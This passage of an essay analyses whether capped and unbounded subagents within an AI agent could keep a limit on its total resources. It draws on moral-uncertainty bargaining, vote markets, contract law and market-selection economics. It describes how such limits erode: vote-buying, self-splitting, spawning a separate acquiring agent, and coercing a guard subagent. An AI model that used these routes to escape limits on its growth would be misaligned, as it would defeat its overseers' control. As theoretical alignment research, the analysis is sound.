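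A cap produces the same kind of caution. In the example with rich and poor states, a fair lottery for control would give the capped subagent an expected utility of 5. If a capped winner passed on everything it couldn't use, the unbounded subagent would expect 86. These figures add up to 91, the most the two can have in total while the capped one gets no more than it needs, so no contract could improve on the lottery for both. The capped subagent would get 5 instead of 10. Most of the benefit it gets from the insurance contract comes from owning property in the first place.

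Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the same proportional shares as Lloyd but use the Nash solution to choose between contracts. Lloyd tentatively uses a method he calls Position Maximin, which also works for theories that don't follow expected utility theory. It is limited to contracts that waste nothing and leave no party worse off than without a deal. A party's satisfaction with a contract is the fraction of these contracts that the party considers no better than that one. The method picks the contract under which the least satisfied party is as satisfied as possible.

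In the insurance example, the eligible contracts form a triangle when r is plotted against p, and Position Maximin selects a line that cuts the triangle's area in half. On that line, the capped subagent's expected utility is about 9.65 and the unbounded one's is about 81.35. One contract on the line gives the capped subagent ten units in the rich state and about 6.5 in the poor one. The capped subagent gets around 29% of its possible gain under Position Maximin and all of it under the Nash solution. Both methods leave both subagents better off, but only the Nash solution provides complete insurance.

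The two theories work less well when a party can't gain anything. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car and could give the money to a malaria charity. His common-sense representative is equally happy with either use of its share, while his utilitarian representative wants all of it to go to the charity. They stipulate that George may do either. A capped subagent that has plenty and faces no risk is in the same position as the common-sense representative, so their ruling would let it keep its surplus or hand it over. But the ruling fits poorly with their second axiom, which rules out keeping the money when giving it would help one party and hurt nobody. Insurance avoids the problem because a capped subagent that might end up poor isn't indifferent.

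### Whether old deals should bind

Lloyd responds to the puzzle about universes by arguing that a person should not be governed by "the dead hand of her past evidence". In his theory, the contracts that count are those the representatives would have signed if they had always known what she knows now.

He works this out in a case called Risk. A person has 100 units to spend now on goods G and H, and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later to spend on goods I and J. She has equal credence in two theories. If g, h, i and j are the amounts spent on each good, an outcome is worth 2g + h + i − 16j on the first theory and g + 2h − 6i + j on the second. The first theory's representative therefore badly wants to avoid spending on J, while the second's prefers J to I.

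If each representative spends its own half as it likes, their expected scores are 0 and 100. They can raise these to 35.71 and 114.71 with a contract. The first spends its current 50 units on H instead of G. In return, the second agrees to spend about half of its later units on I, so that the person would spend 75.21 units on I and 24.79 on J if the extra resources came. In effect, the second representative insures the first against the arrival of the extra resources.

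Now suppose the extra 100 units do arrive. Honouring the contract means spending 75.21 of them on I. Lloyd instead asks what the representatives would have agreed to if they had known the money was coming. They would have spent 55.04 units on I and 44.96 on J. When the money had only a 20% chance of arriving, the second representative expected to lose 1.4 points for each unit moved from J to I. When the money is certain to arrive, the loss is 7 points per unit, so the second representative would agree to move far fewer units for the same compensation.

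The same reasoning applies to credences. If someone has largely given up a theory since its representative signed a contract, Lloyd thinks the theory's rights under that contract should shrink. At each decision, his method reconstructs the person's history of choices as if she had always had her present credences and evidence, and works out the deals that would have followed.

This resolves the puzzle about universes. If the delegates had always known that the universe was small, those who care about vast futures would have had no reason to sell their votes in it. They would have kept influence in proportion to the person's credence in their theories, and the modest delegates would not be in control.

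### What happens to the capped subagent's insurance

Lloyd's rule would also cancel the contract between the capped and unbounded subagents. If the poor state arrives, the agent has ten units. Subagents that had always known this would have had nothing to trade, so each would keep five. If the rich state arrives, a capped subagent that had always known it would have 50 units would have had no reason to buy insurance. Without the contract, the capped subagent's expected utility falls from 10 back to 9.5. The unbounded subagent's is 81.5 if it receives the surplus as a gift, or 45.5 if the surplus stays idle, in which case the rule makes both subagents worse off.

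Insurance is especially vulnerable to a rule of this kind. After a fire, the insurer can always say it wouldn't have sold the policy if it had known the house would burn down. If the rule lets the insurer out of the contract for that reason, the owner has no cover when she needs it.

Other contracts survive, as in another of Lloyd's cases, Priorities, where a person has 100 units to spend now and will certainly have another 100 later. One representative cares most about something she can buy only now, and the other about something she can buy only later. They agree that each will control the period that matters most to her, which raises each one's score from 750 to 1,100. No new evidence arrives between the two purchases, so there is nothing to revise. Under Lloyd's rule, then, representatives can still gain from wanting different things, but not from sharing risk.

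The Risk case contains some of each, which is why the amount spent on I falls to 55.04 units rather than 50. But Lloyd's numbers imply that his rule leaves the first representative worse off than if it had never signed. It gives up 50 points at the start and gets nothing back in the 80% of cases where no extra money comes. In the other 20%, the revised contract leaves it only about 36 points better off than with no deal. Its expected score is therefore about −33, compared with 0 without a contract, while the second representative's rises from 100 to about 143.

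A representative that expected this would refuse to sign. Lloyd's model rules out such refusals by assuming that representatives always expect their contracts about the future to hold, even though the person will later work out new ones. This assumption is defensible if the bargaining is only a way to calculate what a morally uncertain person should do, because then no one is cheated. It is much harder to defend for subagents that really hold resources and can anticipate how the agent will treat their agreements. Once capped subagents learned that their contracts would be replaced, they would stop giving up resources in advance for insurance.

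The case against relying on past evidence is strongest when that evidence was poor. The size of the universe was already a fact, and Tom's delegates lost their votes because nobody had worked it out yet. Lloyd likewise assumes that the person in the Risk case could in principle have known the money was coming. A narrower rule could cancel deals that rested on ignorance of settled facts and keep deals about events that were still a matter of chance when the subagents signed. It would free Tom's delegates from their bargain while letting a capped subagent insure against next year's drought. But it would also cancel insurance against finding that a mine the agent already owns contains less ore than expected, and the capped subagent needs its ten units just as much in that case.

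## The view that agreed rules can keep a cap in force

A capped subagent's insurance is worth something only if the other party honours it later, and under Lloyd's rule the other party might not. If subagents could rely on early promises, a capped one could bargain for lasting protection while it still had something to offer. Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* sketches a theory of agents built on bargains of this kind.

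Ngo had argued earlier that an increasingly intelligent AI would systematise its goals until it was maximising one simple thing. Here he considers how the AI's existing goals might prevent this. He treats them as subagents that understand their situation, try to preserve themselves, and bargain with a further goal of making the agent's goals more systematic. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but don't dominate the result. On these assumptions, a goal that secures influence early can keep it after other subagents have become far more intelligent, much as a person's childhood goals still affect what they do as an adult.

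That would suit a capped subagent, which could secure its ten units while the two sides were evenly matched. But Ngo concedes that self-aware goals become less plausible as subagents get simpler, and many clearly capped goals are simple. One of his examples, a subagent that picks up a cup, has a firm cap but could hardly negotiate a contract. It scores 1 if it succeeds within the next second, 0 if it doesn't and −10 if it knocks the cup over.

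Ngo also asks what would make the agreements binding, since no outside court enforces them. A later version of the agent may find that an earlier one was badly mistaken and that keeping its promises means giving up a lot. Some decision theories recommend keeping a promise when the other party can predict whether you will, but the earlier version would usually not be intelligent enough to predict this. Ngo tentatively argues from symmetry that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the commitments it makes now, so every version gains from a habit of loyalty.

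Ngo adds that past selves' wishes are typically easy to fulfil because the later agent has more resources. That is true of a promise to supply ten units, which become easier to spare as the total grows. But keeping a promise never to exceed 100 units means giving up more as opportunities grow, and an agent that could have had a million units would give up 999,900. He doesn't draw this distinction, but it suggests that loyalty to past selves would protect a capped subagent's own supply much better than it would protect a limit on the whole agent.

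In the comments on a later post, *Distributed vs centralized agents*, Ngo suggests that subagents with different goals could trust each other if they shared "procedural values" such as honesty. His example is the honesty box in a small town, where people pay for goods that nobody is guarding. Wei Dai replies that self-interest can explain this, because a thief risks a good reputation for something worth very little. Dai doubts that the idea is much use when the stakes are large. Ngo answers that groups train such habits into their members, who don't derive them from self-interest. If so, a limit might hold because every subagent had been trained to respect it. But Dai's doubt still applies, because the stakes in breaking a whole-agent limit can be enormous.

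### Votes that nobody can buy

Ngo later proposed a rough model of how a coalition might make decisions. In it, internal traders bet on what the agent will observe, bid in auctions to control its actions and vote on its values. They earn money from accurate predictions and from actions that bring reward, and they spend it on bids, computation and votes. Successful traders therefore have the most say over the agent's values.

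A commenter worried that a rich trader could vote to reward something it found easy and stay rich forever. Ngo replied that each extra unit of spending should buy less influence than the last, perhaps through quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes rises with the square of their number. A trader with a hundred times as much money could then buy only ten times as many votes. Under such a system, a capped subagent could spend its 40 spare units on votes to protect the ten it needs.

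Research on vote markets suggests that the choice of voting system matters a lot. In *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012) study committees whose members can trade votes for money before a majority vote. One of their examples fits a vote on whether to keep a whole-agent limit. Suppose keeping the limit is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary, while removing it is worth 30 to Eve. Without trade, the limit survives by two votes to one. With trade, Maud offers her vote for sale, Eve tries to buy one, and Mary is equally likely to buy or sell. If the market chooses at random between competing buyers, Eve gets two of the three votes, enough to remove the limit, 75% of the time.

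The traders would behave the same way if Eve's stake were only 15, less than the other two's combined 22. In the equilibrium that Casella and colleagues construct, any trade produces a dictator, who is always one of the two members with the most intense preferences. When the researchers ran such markets in a laboratory, dictators were less common than predicted, but their frequency rose with experience and reached 80% in late rounds of small markets. *Democracy undone. Systematic minority advantage in competitive vote markets* (2014) finds that only the most intense voter on each side tries to buy votes. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, however small the minority is.

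An unbounded subagent that would gain a lot from growth is in Eve's position, so a limit is fragile if the votes that support it are for sale. Banning the sale of votes would stop the subagent from buying them, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to vote for the limit. Suppose two capped subagents that have enough and one unbounded subagent vote on whether to double the agent's size. The capped subagents are indifferent, and if they abstain, the proposal passes one to zero.

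Subagents could also get round the ban by swapping votes on different issues. A capped subagent that still needed three units might support growth in return for help getting them. Casella and colleagues cite examples by Riker and Brams (1973) in which a swap benefits the two voters who make it but leaves the committee with a Pareto-inferior result.

### What kind of right a capped subagent needs

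*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three kinds of legal protection. Under a property rule, someone can take what you own only by paying a price you accept. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without your agreement by paying a price that an official body sets, as when a government takes land for a park. Under an inalienability rule, such as a ban on selling votes, you can't sell what you own even to a willing buyer.

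Property and liability rules lead to almost the same result for the capped subagent's 40 spare units. A property rule lets the capped subagent refuse to part with them, but the subagent has no reason to refuse. A liability rule lets the unbounded subagent take them for what they are worth to their owner, which is nothing. Only inalienability reliably keeps them with the capped subagent. A property rule protects the ten units that the capped subagent needs better than a liability rule does, because an official valuation could be too low. Calabresi and Melamed make this point about a landowner with a sentimental attachment to his land.

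Forbidding a sale that both sides would accept needs some justification. Calabresi and Melamed give harm to third parties as one. If a man wants to sell his land to a polluter, for example, the neighbours who would be harmed may be too numerous to organise and pay him not to. Another justification is self-protection, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so he couldn't give in to temptation. Inside an agent, the third parties would be subagents that object to growth, and Ulysses would be a capped subagent that might need its spare units later. If neither is present, the ban wastes 40 units.

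Calabresi and Melamed also stress that every right needs enforcement. If a small man owns a cabbage patch and his larger neighbour wants a cabbage, the neighbour will get it unless the state steps in. An agent may contain nothing like a state, so any contract between its subagents depends on someone having a motive to enforce it.

### Protecting the capped subagent's share

Suppose a normal period brings 100 units and a lean one brings 10. The table compares a permanent gift of the 40 spare units with four alternatives. It assumes that the capped subagent passes on its spare units whenever the terms allow, and that a permanent transfer leaves it owning a tenth of whatever arrives later. Applying these terms to subagents is an inference from law and economics.

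| Terms | Capped goal, normal period | Unbounded goal, normal period | Idle, normal period | Capped subagent's units, lean period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent gift | 10 | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| Shares that nobody can transfer | 10 | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Lease for one period | 10 | 90 | 0 | 5 |
| Permanent transfer with limits on use | 10 | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| New 50/50 split each period | 10 | 90 | 0 | 5 |

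*Shares that nobody can transfer* prevent the capped subagent from giving away its half, but they leave 40% of the agent's resources unused in every normal period. They also rule out the insurance contract described earlier, so a ban on transfers would hurt the capped subagent, which it is meant to protect. Neither side has much reason to enforce the ban, and the capped subagent could evade it by spending its 40 surplus units directly on the unbounded goal.

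*Leasing* puts all 100 units to use and still leaves the capped subagent with half the resources in a lean period. The capped subagent has a motive to enforce the lease unless it is sure it will always have enough. The main risk is that it may not get the units back, because the unbounded subagent could use them up or become the only one able to operate them.

In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a similar problem with a power plant built beside a coal mine. Once the plant depends on that mine, the mine's owner can demand a high price for cleaner coal. Buying the mine would solve this unless its manager were indispensable, because the manager could then make the same demand while working for the plant's owner. A capped subagent that had leased out resources it no longer knew how to use would likewise have legal ownership but little control.

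*Limits on use* would let the unbounded subagent keep the 40 units permanently, provided it didn't spend them on acquiring more. For example, it could plant trees with them but not buy land. This would forgo whatever growth the land would have made possible. The condition is easy to evade because units are interchangeable. If the subagent planned to spend 60 units on trees and 30 on land, it could put all 40 restricted units towards the trees and buy the land with its own. The condition would make no difference unless it wanted to spend more than 50 units on land. Extending the condition to all 90 units would prevent this, but a capped subagent that has enough has no reason to ask for the extension or to check how the units are spent.

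*A new 50/50 split each period* stops past trades from building up into permanent control, much as Lloyd's method reassigns shares to match a person's current credences. But it discourages saving. Suppose the unbounded subagent saves 20 units, which double to 40 by the next period. If the capped subagent receives half of them and leaves its half idle, the unbounded subagent gets back only the 20 it saved. The capped subagent would want to enforce the split in periods when resources are scarce, which is when the unbounded subagent would most want to avoid it.

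The unbounded subagent could spend everything just before each split of resources. It could also divide itself in two, and if every subagent received an equal share, the two halves would together get two thirds of the resources. Rules about who counts as a subagent would therefore matter as much as rules about property. Ngo thinks coalitions may need to reorganise their subagents from time to time, but notes that subagents would find it hard to trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

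### Who would pay for a whole-agent limit?

An agent could keep to a fair division of its resources and still grow from 100 units to a million. To prevent this, the contract could let the capped subagent veto any plan that takes the total above 100. The unbounded subagent would lose more with every opportunity it had to pass up.

But a capped subagent that has enough has no reason to use this veto, and it might even want the agent to grow. If lean periods cut the agent's total by 90%, a subagent with a half share would get only 5 units in a lean period from a 100-unit agent but the full 10 from a 200-unit agent, so it would vote to double the agent's size.

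The main difficulty for the view that agreed rules can keep a cap in force is that subagents with caps may not be willing to give anything up for a limit on the whole agent. The limit would then need support from someone who cares about the total, such as a subagent that objects to growth or a person outside the agent. Ngo mentions one way outsiders could help. A subagent aligned with humans might gain influence over an AI because it could easily warn people that other subagents were misaligned, even if it never did so.

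Several subagents that each mildly dislike growth might still fail to stop it. In an example from Calabresi and Melamed, a town's 100,000 residents each value a park at $100, or $10 million in total, and the land would cost $8 million. The residents may still not raise the money, because each can claim not to want the park and hope the others will pay. Subagents that would all benefit from a limit could be just as reluctant to contribute to monitoring it.

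One solution is to include a subagent whose only goal is to guard the limit. Its motive to enforce the limit wouldn't depend on how much the other subagents had. Depending on its utility function, though, it might still agree to a breach. If its utility falls by one for every unit above 100, it would accept a certain total of 110 to avoid a 10% chance of 300, because the expected excess is 10 units rather than 20. An unbounded subagent able to create that risk could use it to make the guarding subagent accept 110.

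Alternatively, the guard's utility could be 1 if the total stays within 100 and 0 otherwise. It would then reject that deal, since a certain breach is worse for it than a 10% chance of one. But once the total had passed 100, the guard's utility would be 0 however high the total went, so it would have no reason to stop the total from reaching a million. Its utility would have to drop sharply at 100 and keep falling to give it a reason both to prevent any breach and to keep a breach small.

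Guarding also uses resources. A guard that wants to be as sure as possible that the limit holds could always use another unit for monitoring, like Arbital's AI that keeps checking the paint on its pink car. The guard's budget would need its own limit, and the other subagents would have a motive to argue for a low one.

Even an incorruptible guard can block only what it recognises as growth. The unbounded subagent could set up a separate agent to acquire the resources, much as the lazy AI builds a hard-working servant. A limit on what the subagent owns would not prevent this. The limit would be harder to evade if it covered everything the subagent causes, but that is also much harder to measure.

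### Cases the contract does not cover

Suppose the contract limits the agent to 100 units of energy, and the agent later learns to run copies of itself on borrowed computers. Someone has to decide whether the energy those computers use counts towards the limit. Hart calls the right to decide what a contract leaves open a residual control right, and argues that owning something means having this right over it. In his example of a plant that buys coal from a mine, both parties know at the start that the plant will need pure coal, but they can't list every impurity that might matter. Ten years later ash turns out to be the problem, and the contract may allow the mine to supply coal with a lot of ash.

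If the unbounded subagent has residual control, it will decide that borrowed computers don't count. Giving that control to the guard would protect the limit better, but Hart also describes a drawback. A mine manager who needs the owner's permission to try a new idea has less reason to come up with one, because the owner can demand part of the gains. An unbounded subagent might likewise stop looking for improvements if the guard could block them all, including those that didn't involve growth.

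Control can instead depend on circumstances. In a model by Aghion and Bolton (1992) that Hart discusses, an entrepreneur runs a company in some situations and an investor takes over in others. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) found such arrangements in real venture capital contracts, some of which gave the investor control if earnings fell below a set level. An agent could similarly give its unbounded subagent control while the total was below 90 units and transfer control to the guard above that. The transfer would require a measure of the total that the unbounded subagent couldn't manipulate.

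Aghion and Bolton's model also helps explain why bargaining can't always correct a bad allocation of control. If the investor has control and plans something the entrepreneur would hate, the entrepreneur may be unable to afford to buy the investor off. By contrast, a capped subagent may have plenty of spare units to offer, but once it has enough, offering it more gives it no reason to enforce a limit.

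Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, argue that extra clauses can make a contract worse, so it may not be best for the subagents to write one for every case they can foresee. In their model, a clause helps in the event it covers, but it also gives the parties something else to argue from when an uncovered event occurs. Each party feels entitled to more than half of the gains from a new deal, and a party that gets less than that does its job grudgingly, which leaves the other party worse off.

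Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart show that leaving a foreseeable event out of a contract can be better for both parties, because an extra clause can widen their disagreement over events the contract doesn't cover. Suppose a new deal would bring a gain of 40 units and each side feels entitled to 60% of it, or 24 units. An even split gives each 20, so each feels short-changed by 4. Now suppose the contract has one clause for droughts and another for windfalls, and the agent unexpectedly gains the ability to copy itself. If the capped subagent argues from the drought clause and the unbounded one from the windfall clause, their expectations could be much further apart. This argument depends on a human tendency to feel aggrieved, which subagents may not share. If they don't, more detailed contracts look more attractive, though a clause would still be useless in cases nobody had thought of.

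### Should subagents pay for harming each other's goals?

Another approach is to let the agent grow but make the subagents that benefit compensate those that object. Suppose growth would bring the unbounded subagent 50 units, and making up for the harm to an objecting subagent would take 80. If the unbounded subagent must compensate the objector, it won't go ahead. If the objector must instead compensate the unbounded subagent for giving up growth, it needs to offer at least 50 units. If it owns only 30, growth goes ahead even though the harm is greater than the gain.

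If the harm were equivalent to 20 units instead, the agent would grow under either rule, and the rule would determine only whether the objector received anything. Calabresi and Melamed make a similar point about a noisy man and a neighbour who likes silence. If bargaining costs nothing, the two will reach an efficient agreement whoever starts with the right. But the right makes its owner richer, which can change how much noise they agree on.

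Making the objector pay also invites extortion. A subagent could threaten to do something it barely wants to do, just to collect a payment for stopping. One remedy is to limit the payment to what the subagent loses by switching to its second choice. If the other side pays instead, a subagent that objects to nearly everything could collect from everyone. Weighting its claims by its share of the agent's resources would reduce this problem, but might leave a small subagent with too little compensation for a serious harm.

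Neither rule helps a capped subagent that merely has enough, since growth does it no harm. Compensation also lets an unbounded subagent keep growing as long as it pays. If each expansion caused 80 units of harm, the unbounded subagent would pay whenever an expansion was worth more than that. Some harms have no price that everyone would accept, and Calabresi and Melamed think the law must then either ignore the harm or forbid the sale that causes it. Similarly, if no payment would make a subagent accept growth, only a prohibition would protect its goal.

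## Whether repeated trade favours unbounded goals

Even a strict prohibition has to hold through many rounds of trade, and small shifts of resources in each round can eventually change which subagent is in control. Economists have studied this kind of shift in financial markets by asking who holds the wealth in the long run. According to the market selection hypothesis, traders who forecast badly lose money to traders who forecast well, until only the good forecasters have any wealth.

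In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) trace the idea of market selection to a debate in the early 1950s about whether firms maximise profits. Milton Friedman and other economists argued that managers need not know how to maximise profits, because firms that happen to act like profit maximisers will grow and the rest will shrink. Blume and Easley warn against taking the comparison with natural selection too far, since markets have nothing that corresponds to genes. The process they study moves wealth between traders without changing what the traders want. Repeated trade between subagents with fixed goals would likewise change how much each one owns.

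The usual measure of a trader's success is its consumption share, the fraction of all resources it uses. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, call a trader extinct if this share tends to zero over time. Such a trader may still consume more every year, as long as total consumption grows faster.

### Yan's survival index

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, showed that a single number decides which trader survives. Cvitanic, Jouini and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*, write this survival index as

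κ = ρ + γ(μ − σ²/2) + ½δ²

The trader with the lowest κ ends up consuming almost everything, and every other trader's share goes to zero.

The term ρ measures impatience. A trader with a ρ of 0.03 values utility a year from now about 3% less than utility today.

The term ½δ² is the penalty for a wrong forecast, where δ is the trader's error about the growth rate of total resources, divided by σ, the volatility of that growth. Because the error is squared, overestimating growth carries the same penalty as underestimating it by the same amount, and doubling the error quadruples the penalty.

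The middle term of the index is γ(μ − σ²/2). Here γ is relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra units lose their value as a trader gets richer. If a trader's holdings double, an extra unit is worth half as much as before when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2. The other factor, μ − σ²/2, is the growth rate of total resources on a typical path. It is lower than the expected growth rate, μ, because gains and losses compound. A total that is equally likely to rise by 50% or fall by 40% grows by 5% on average, but one rise and one fall together leave it 10% smaller.

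Suppose total resources typically grow by 2% a year with a volatility of 4%, and two investors, Nora and Omar, both have a ρ of 0.01. Nora forecasts growth correctly and has a γ of 2, so her index is 0.05. Omar always overestimates annual growth by half a percentage point, but his γ is 1.5. His index is lower, at about 0.048, so he takes over the market. If he had Nora's γ, his index would be about 0.058 and she would win. Yan also concludes that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently wrong beliefs dominate.

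The process can take a very long time. If Omar and Nora both had a γ of 2 and started with equal shares, his consumption would typically take about 177 years to fall to half of hers. In Yan's calibrations, selection is also "excessively slow". An agent's subagents could trade much faster than investors do, but that alone wouldn't speed up selection, because shares in these models move when the total changes or when events favour one forecast over another.

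The index depends on strong assumptions. The traders live forever and have power utility functions, which keep γ the same at every level of wealth. They divide a total that comes from outside and that their actions don't affect. They trade in what economists call a complete market, where they can buy and sell claims on every possible future.

Several papers relax the assumption that errors stay constant. Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, considers a market with an accurate trader and one who has the same preferences but may be optimistic in some years and pessimistic in others. The mistaken trader's share vanishes exactly when the running total of her squared errors grows without limit. Later pessimism therefore does not offset earlier optimism, but a trader whose errors shrink fast enough keeps a share permanently.

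*Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev 2012) adds traders who learn about growth from a public signal and may misjudge how informative it is. In one example, the true correlation between the signal and the shocks to growth is 0.5, and a trader who ignores the signal as noise outlasts one who believes the correlation is above 8/9. Selection for accurate beliefs therefore doesn't always favour the trader who pays more attention to evidence.

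### Why growth rewards a larger appetite

Muraviev also confirms that, other things being equal, the least risk-averse trader survives in a growing economy, because of how traders share a growing total. Two subagents who agree about the future and are equally patient trade claims until no further exchange could help both. The ratio between the values they place on an extra unit is then the same whatever the total turns out to be.

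Suppose one subagent has the utility function ln(c) (γ = 1) and the other has −1/c (γ = 2), where c is the number of units each one gets. The first function rises without limit, while the second has a ceiling at zero, which it approaches more gradually than the soft cap approaches its own ceiling.

Suppose they split 100 units evenly. If the logarithmic subagent's amount later grows 16-fold, from 50 to 800, an extra unit is worth 1/16 as much to it as before. To keep the ratio fixed, an extra unit must also become worth 1/16 as much to the subagent with the ceiling, which happens when that subagent's amount quadruples to 200. It then has 20% of a total of 1,000 units. If the total is a million units, it gets about 7,050, or 0.7%.

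The same arithmetic favours the subagent with the ceiling when the total shrinks. If the agent's total fell to 10 units, that subagent would get about 8.5 of them. The index also reverses when typical growth is negative, so a high γ lowers κ and the more risk-averse trader survives. When typical growth is zero, γ has no effect on the index.

However, the outcome depends on γ rather than on whether a goal has a ceiling. In a growing economy, a subagent with a γ of 2 drives out one with a γ of 3, although both utility functions have ceilings. A subagent with a γ of 0.5 would likewise drive out the logarithmic one, although both goals are unbounded. In the case of an agent with one capped subagent and two unbounded ones, a gift of surplus left open how the unbounded ones would divide it. If those two differ in γ and the total keeps growing, trade over possible futures would eventually give nearly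 everything to the one with the lower γ.

Muraviev finds an exception for traders who compare themselves with others. Such a trader gets utility from consumption relative to a standard of living that rises with the economy's past total consumption. β measures how strongly this standard affects the trader, and γ + (1 − γ)β replaces γ in the index. If β is 1, this expression equals 1 for every trader. If β is above 1 for everyone, the usual result reverses and the most risk-averse trader survives.

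For subagents, this suggests that it matters whether a cap is a fixed amount or a proportion. A subagent that wants ten units falls behind as the agent grows, while one that wants a tenth of whatever the agent has may keep its share. But the second subagent keeps its share only because it wants more units every time the agent grows, so no fixed amount will satisfy its goal.

### Limits on the total and on risk aversion

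Kogan and colleagues asked how far the market selection hypothesis extends beyond power utility. Their two traders have the same utility function, which can take almost any standard form, and differ only in their beliefs. The market is complete and trading costs nothing. They prove that if the traders' beliefs keep diverging, the less accurate trader becomes extinct when either relative risk aversion never exceeds some maximum or total resources always stay between two fixed positive amounts.

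Both conditions matter because traders who disagree about probabilities also come to disagree about how much an extra unit is worth. When relative risk aversion has a maximum, two traders can value an extra unit very differently only if they consume very different amounts. If risk aversion rises steeply with wealth, a small difference in consumption is enough, and the mistaken trader can keep a substantial share.

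A limit on the agent's total could also keep a capped subagent from losing share. In the example with the utility functions ln(c) and −1/c, the capped subagent (−1/c) loses share only because the total grows. If a whole-agent limit held the total at 100 units, equally patient subagents with the same beliefs would keep their 50/50 split indefinitely. A capped subagent that cared about its future share could therefore have a motive to support such a limit, even if it had no objection to growth as such. One that cares only about its own units has no such motive, because growth gives it more units even as its share falls. A limit would not protect a subagent that was less patient than the others or had less accurate beliefs.

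Under the soft cap, 1 − e^(−x/10), a subagent's relative risk aversion has no maximum. It equals x/10, which is 5 when the subagent holds 50 units and 100,000 when it holds a million. The index needs a single value of γ, so it can't be applied directly to this function.

Kogan and colleagues examine a function that behaves like the soft cap once consumption passes one unit. In a steadily growing economy, the less accurate trader's share then tends to one half, even though that trader stays wrong. They also show that when two traders agree about the future and their relative risk aversion rises without limit, their shares become equal however unequally they started. Two subagents with identical soft caps illustrate why. Efficient trade keeps a constant gap between their amounts, so if they start with 75 and 25 units, the gap stays at 50. When the total reaches a million units, they get 500,025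 and 499,975.

Softly capped subagents therefore need not drive each other out. But Kogan and colleagues give both traders the same utility function, so their theorems don't cover trade between a softly capped subagent and an unbounded one.

### A soft cap against a logarithmic goal

That case is simple enough to work out from the same condition for efficient sharing. The result is an inference from these market models and assumes that the subagents agree about the future, are equally patient, can trade claims on every possible total, and keep their promises.

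Let c_B be the capped subagent's amount, with utility 1 − e^(−c_B/10), and let c_U be the unbounded subagent's amount, with utility ln(c_U). An efficient contract maximises the capped subagent's utility plus λ times the unbounded one's, where λ is the weight on the unbounded subagent. At the best division, moving a tiny amount from one to the other changes nothing, so

(1/10)·e^(−c_B/10) = λ/c_U

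and therefore

c_B = 10·ln(c_U/(10λ))

If the two subagents split a total of 100 evenly, λ is about 0.034, and the formula simplifies to c_B = 50 + 10·ln(c_U/50). Each time the unbounded subagent's amount grows tenfold, the capped subagent gets another 23 units. The last column of the table again shows the soft cap interpreted as the probability that the capped subagent achieves its goal.

| Agent's total | Capped subagent's units | Its share of the total | Its chance of failure |
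|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 92% | 40% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 1 in 148 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 7.9% | 1 in 2,700 |
| 10,000 | 103 | 1.0% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 | 0.015% | 1 in 3 million |

The capped subagent is heading for extinction as Kogan and colleagues define it, because its share of the agent's resources tends to zero. Yet it has almost three times as many units as at the start and is almost certain to achieve its goal. "Extinction" here describes who uses the agent's resources and does not mean that the capped subagent has lost out. Whether it has lost control depends on how the agent makes decisions. If votes are proportional to resources, a subagent with 0.015% of them has almost no say.

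The starting split was an assumption. In practice, λ would depend on what each subagent owned and how likely each total was. That hardly affects the result when the total is large, because making λ ten times smaller would give the capped subagent only about 23 more units out of the million. The assumption that the subagents trade in advance matters far more. If each subagent owned half of whatever arrived and they never traded claims on the future, the split would stay 50/50 at every total, as in the earlier example without risk-sharing.

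Greater patience doesn't stop a softly capped subagent from losing its share either. If the unbounded subagent discounts the future by one percentage point more per year, the formula gives the capped subagent an extra 0.1 units each year, or 100 units after a thousand years. Over the same period, growth of 2% a year would multiply the agent's total by about 400 million. A steady advantage in forecasting also typically adds a fixed number of units per year, but the capped subagent's amount would need to grow exponentially to keep its share.

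Patience can more easily offset the disadvantage of a capped goal when utility approaches its ceiling more gradually. With 2% growth, a subagent with the utility function −1/c has an index two percentage points higher than that of an equally patient logarithmic subagent. It would survive if the logarithmic one's discount rate were more than two points higher than its own. A capped subagent's survival can therefore depend on how fast its interest in further units fades, which the term "capped" doesn't specify.

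A subagent with a tiny share also keeps some influence over decisions about risk. Cvitanic and colleagues find that different traders dominate in very good times, in very bad times and in the distant future, and that traders who don't survive can still affect the prices of some assets. Majumdar explains that an extra unit is worth most when resources are scarce, so a trader who expects scarcity more than others do can affect today's prices even after her share has dwindled. Similarly, the capped subagent in the table uses 149 of a million units, but it would own about nine tenths of what remained if the agent collapsed to ten units. An agent that weighed its subagents' interests this way would still spend something to avoid a collapse for the capped subagent's sake.

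### When too much appetite leads to ruin

A subagent with a γ of zero can do disastrously badly, even though the index seems to favour the smallest possible γ. Such a subagent is risk-neutral, with the utility function x, so it values each extra unit as much as the last.

Suppose a gambler can repeatedly stake any part of her wealth on a bet that she has a 60% chance of winning. If she wins, she gains as much as she staked, and otherwise she loses the stake. A risk-neutral gambler stakes everything every time, because each unit staked returns 1.2 units on average. After ten rounds her expected wealth is about 6.2 times what she started with. But she goes broke unless she wins all ten bets, so the probability that she is broke by then is 99.4%.

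A gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth stakes 20% of it each time, so her wealth grows by a steady percentage. This rule, the Kelly criterion, comes from a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly and gives the highest long-run growth rate. A softly capped gambler with the utility function 1 − e^(−x/10) would stake about two units each time, however rich she became, so her wealth would grow by a steady amount. If both started with 50 units and won 60 bets out of 100, the Kelly gambler would have about 375 units and the capped gambler about 91. After 120 wins in 200 bets, the Kelly gambler would have about 2,800 units and the capped gambler about 131.

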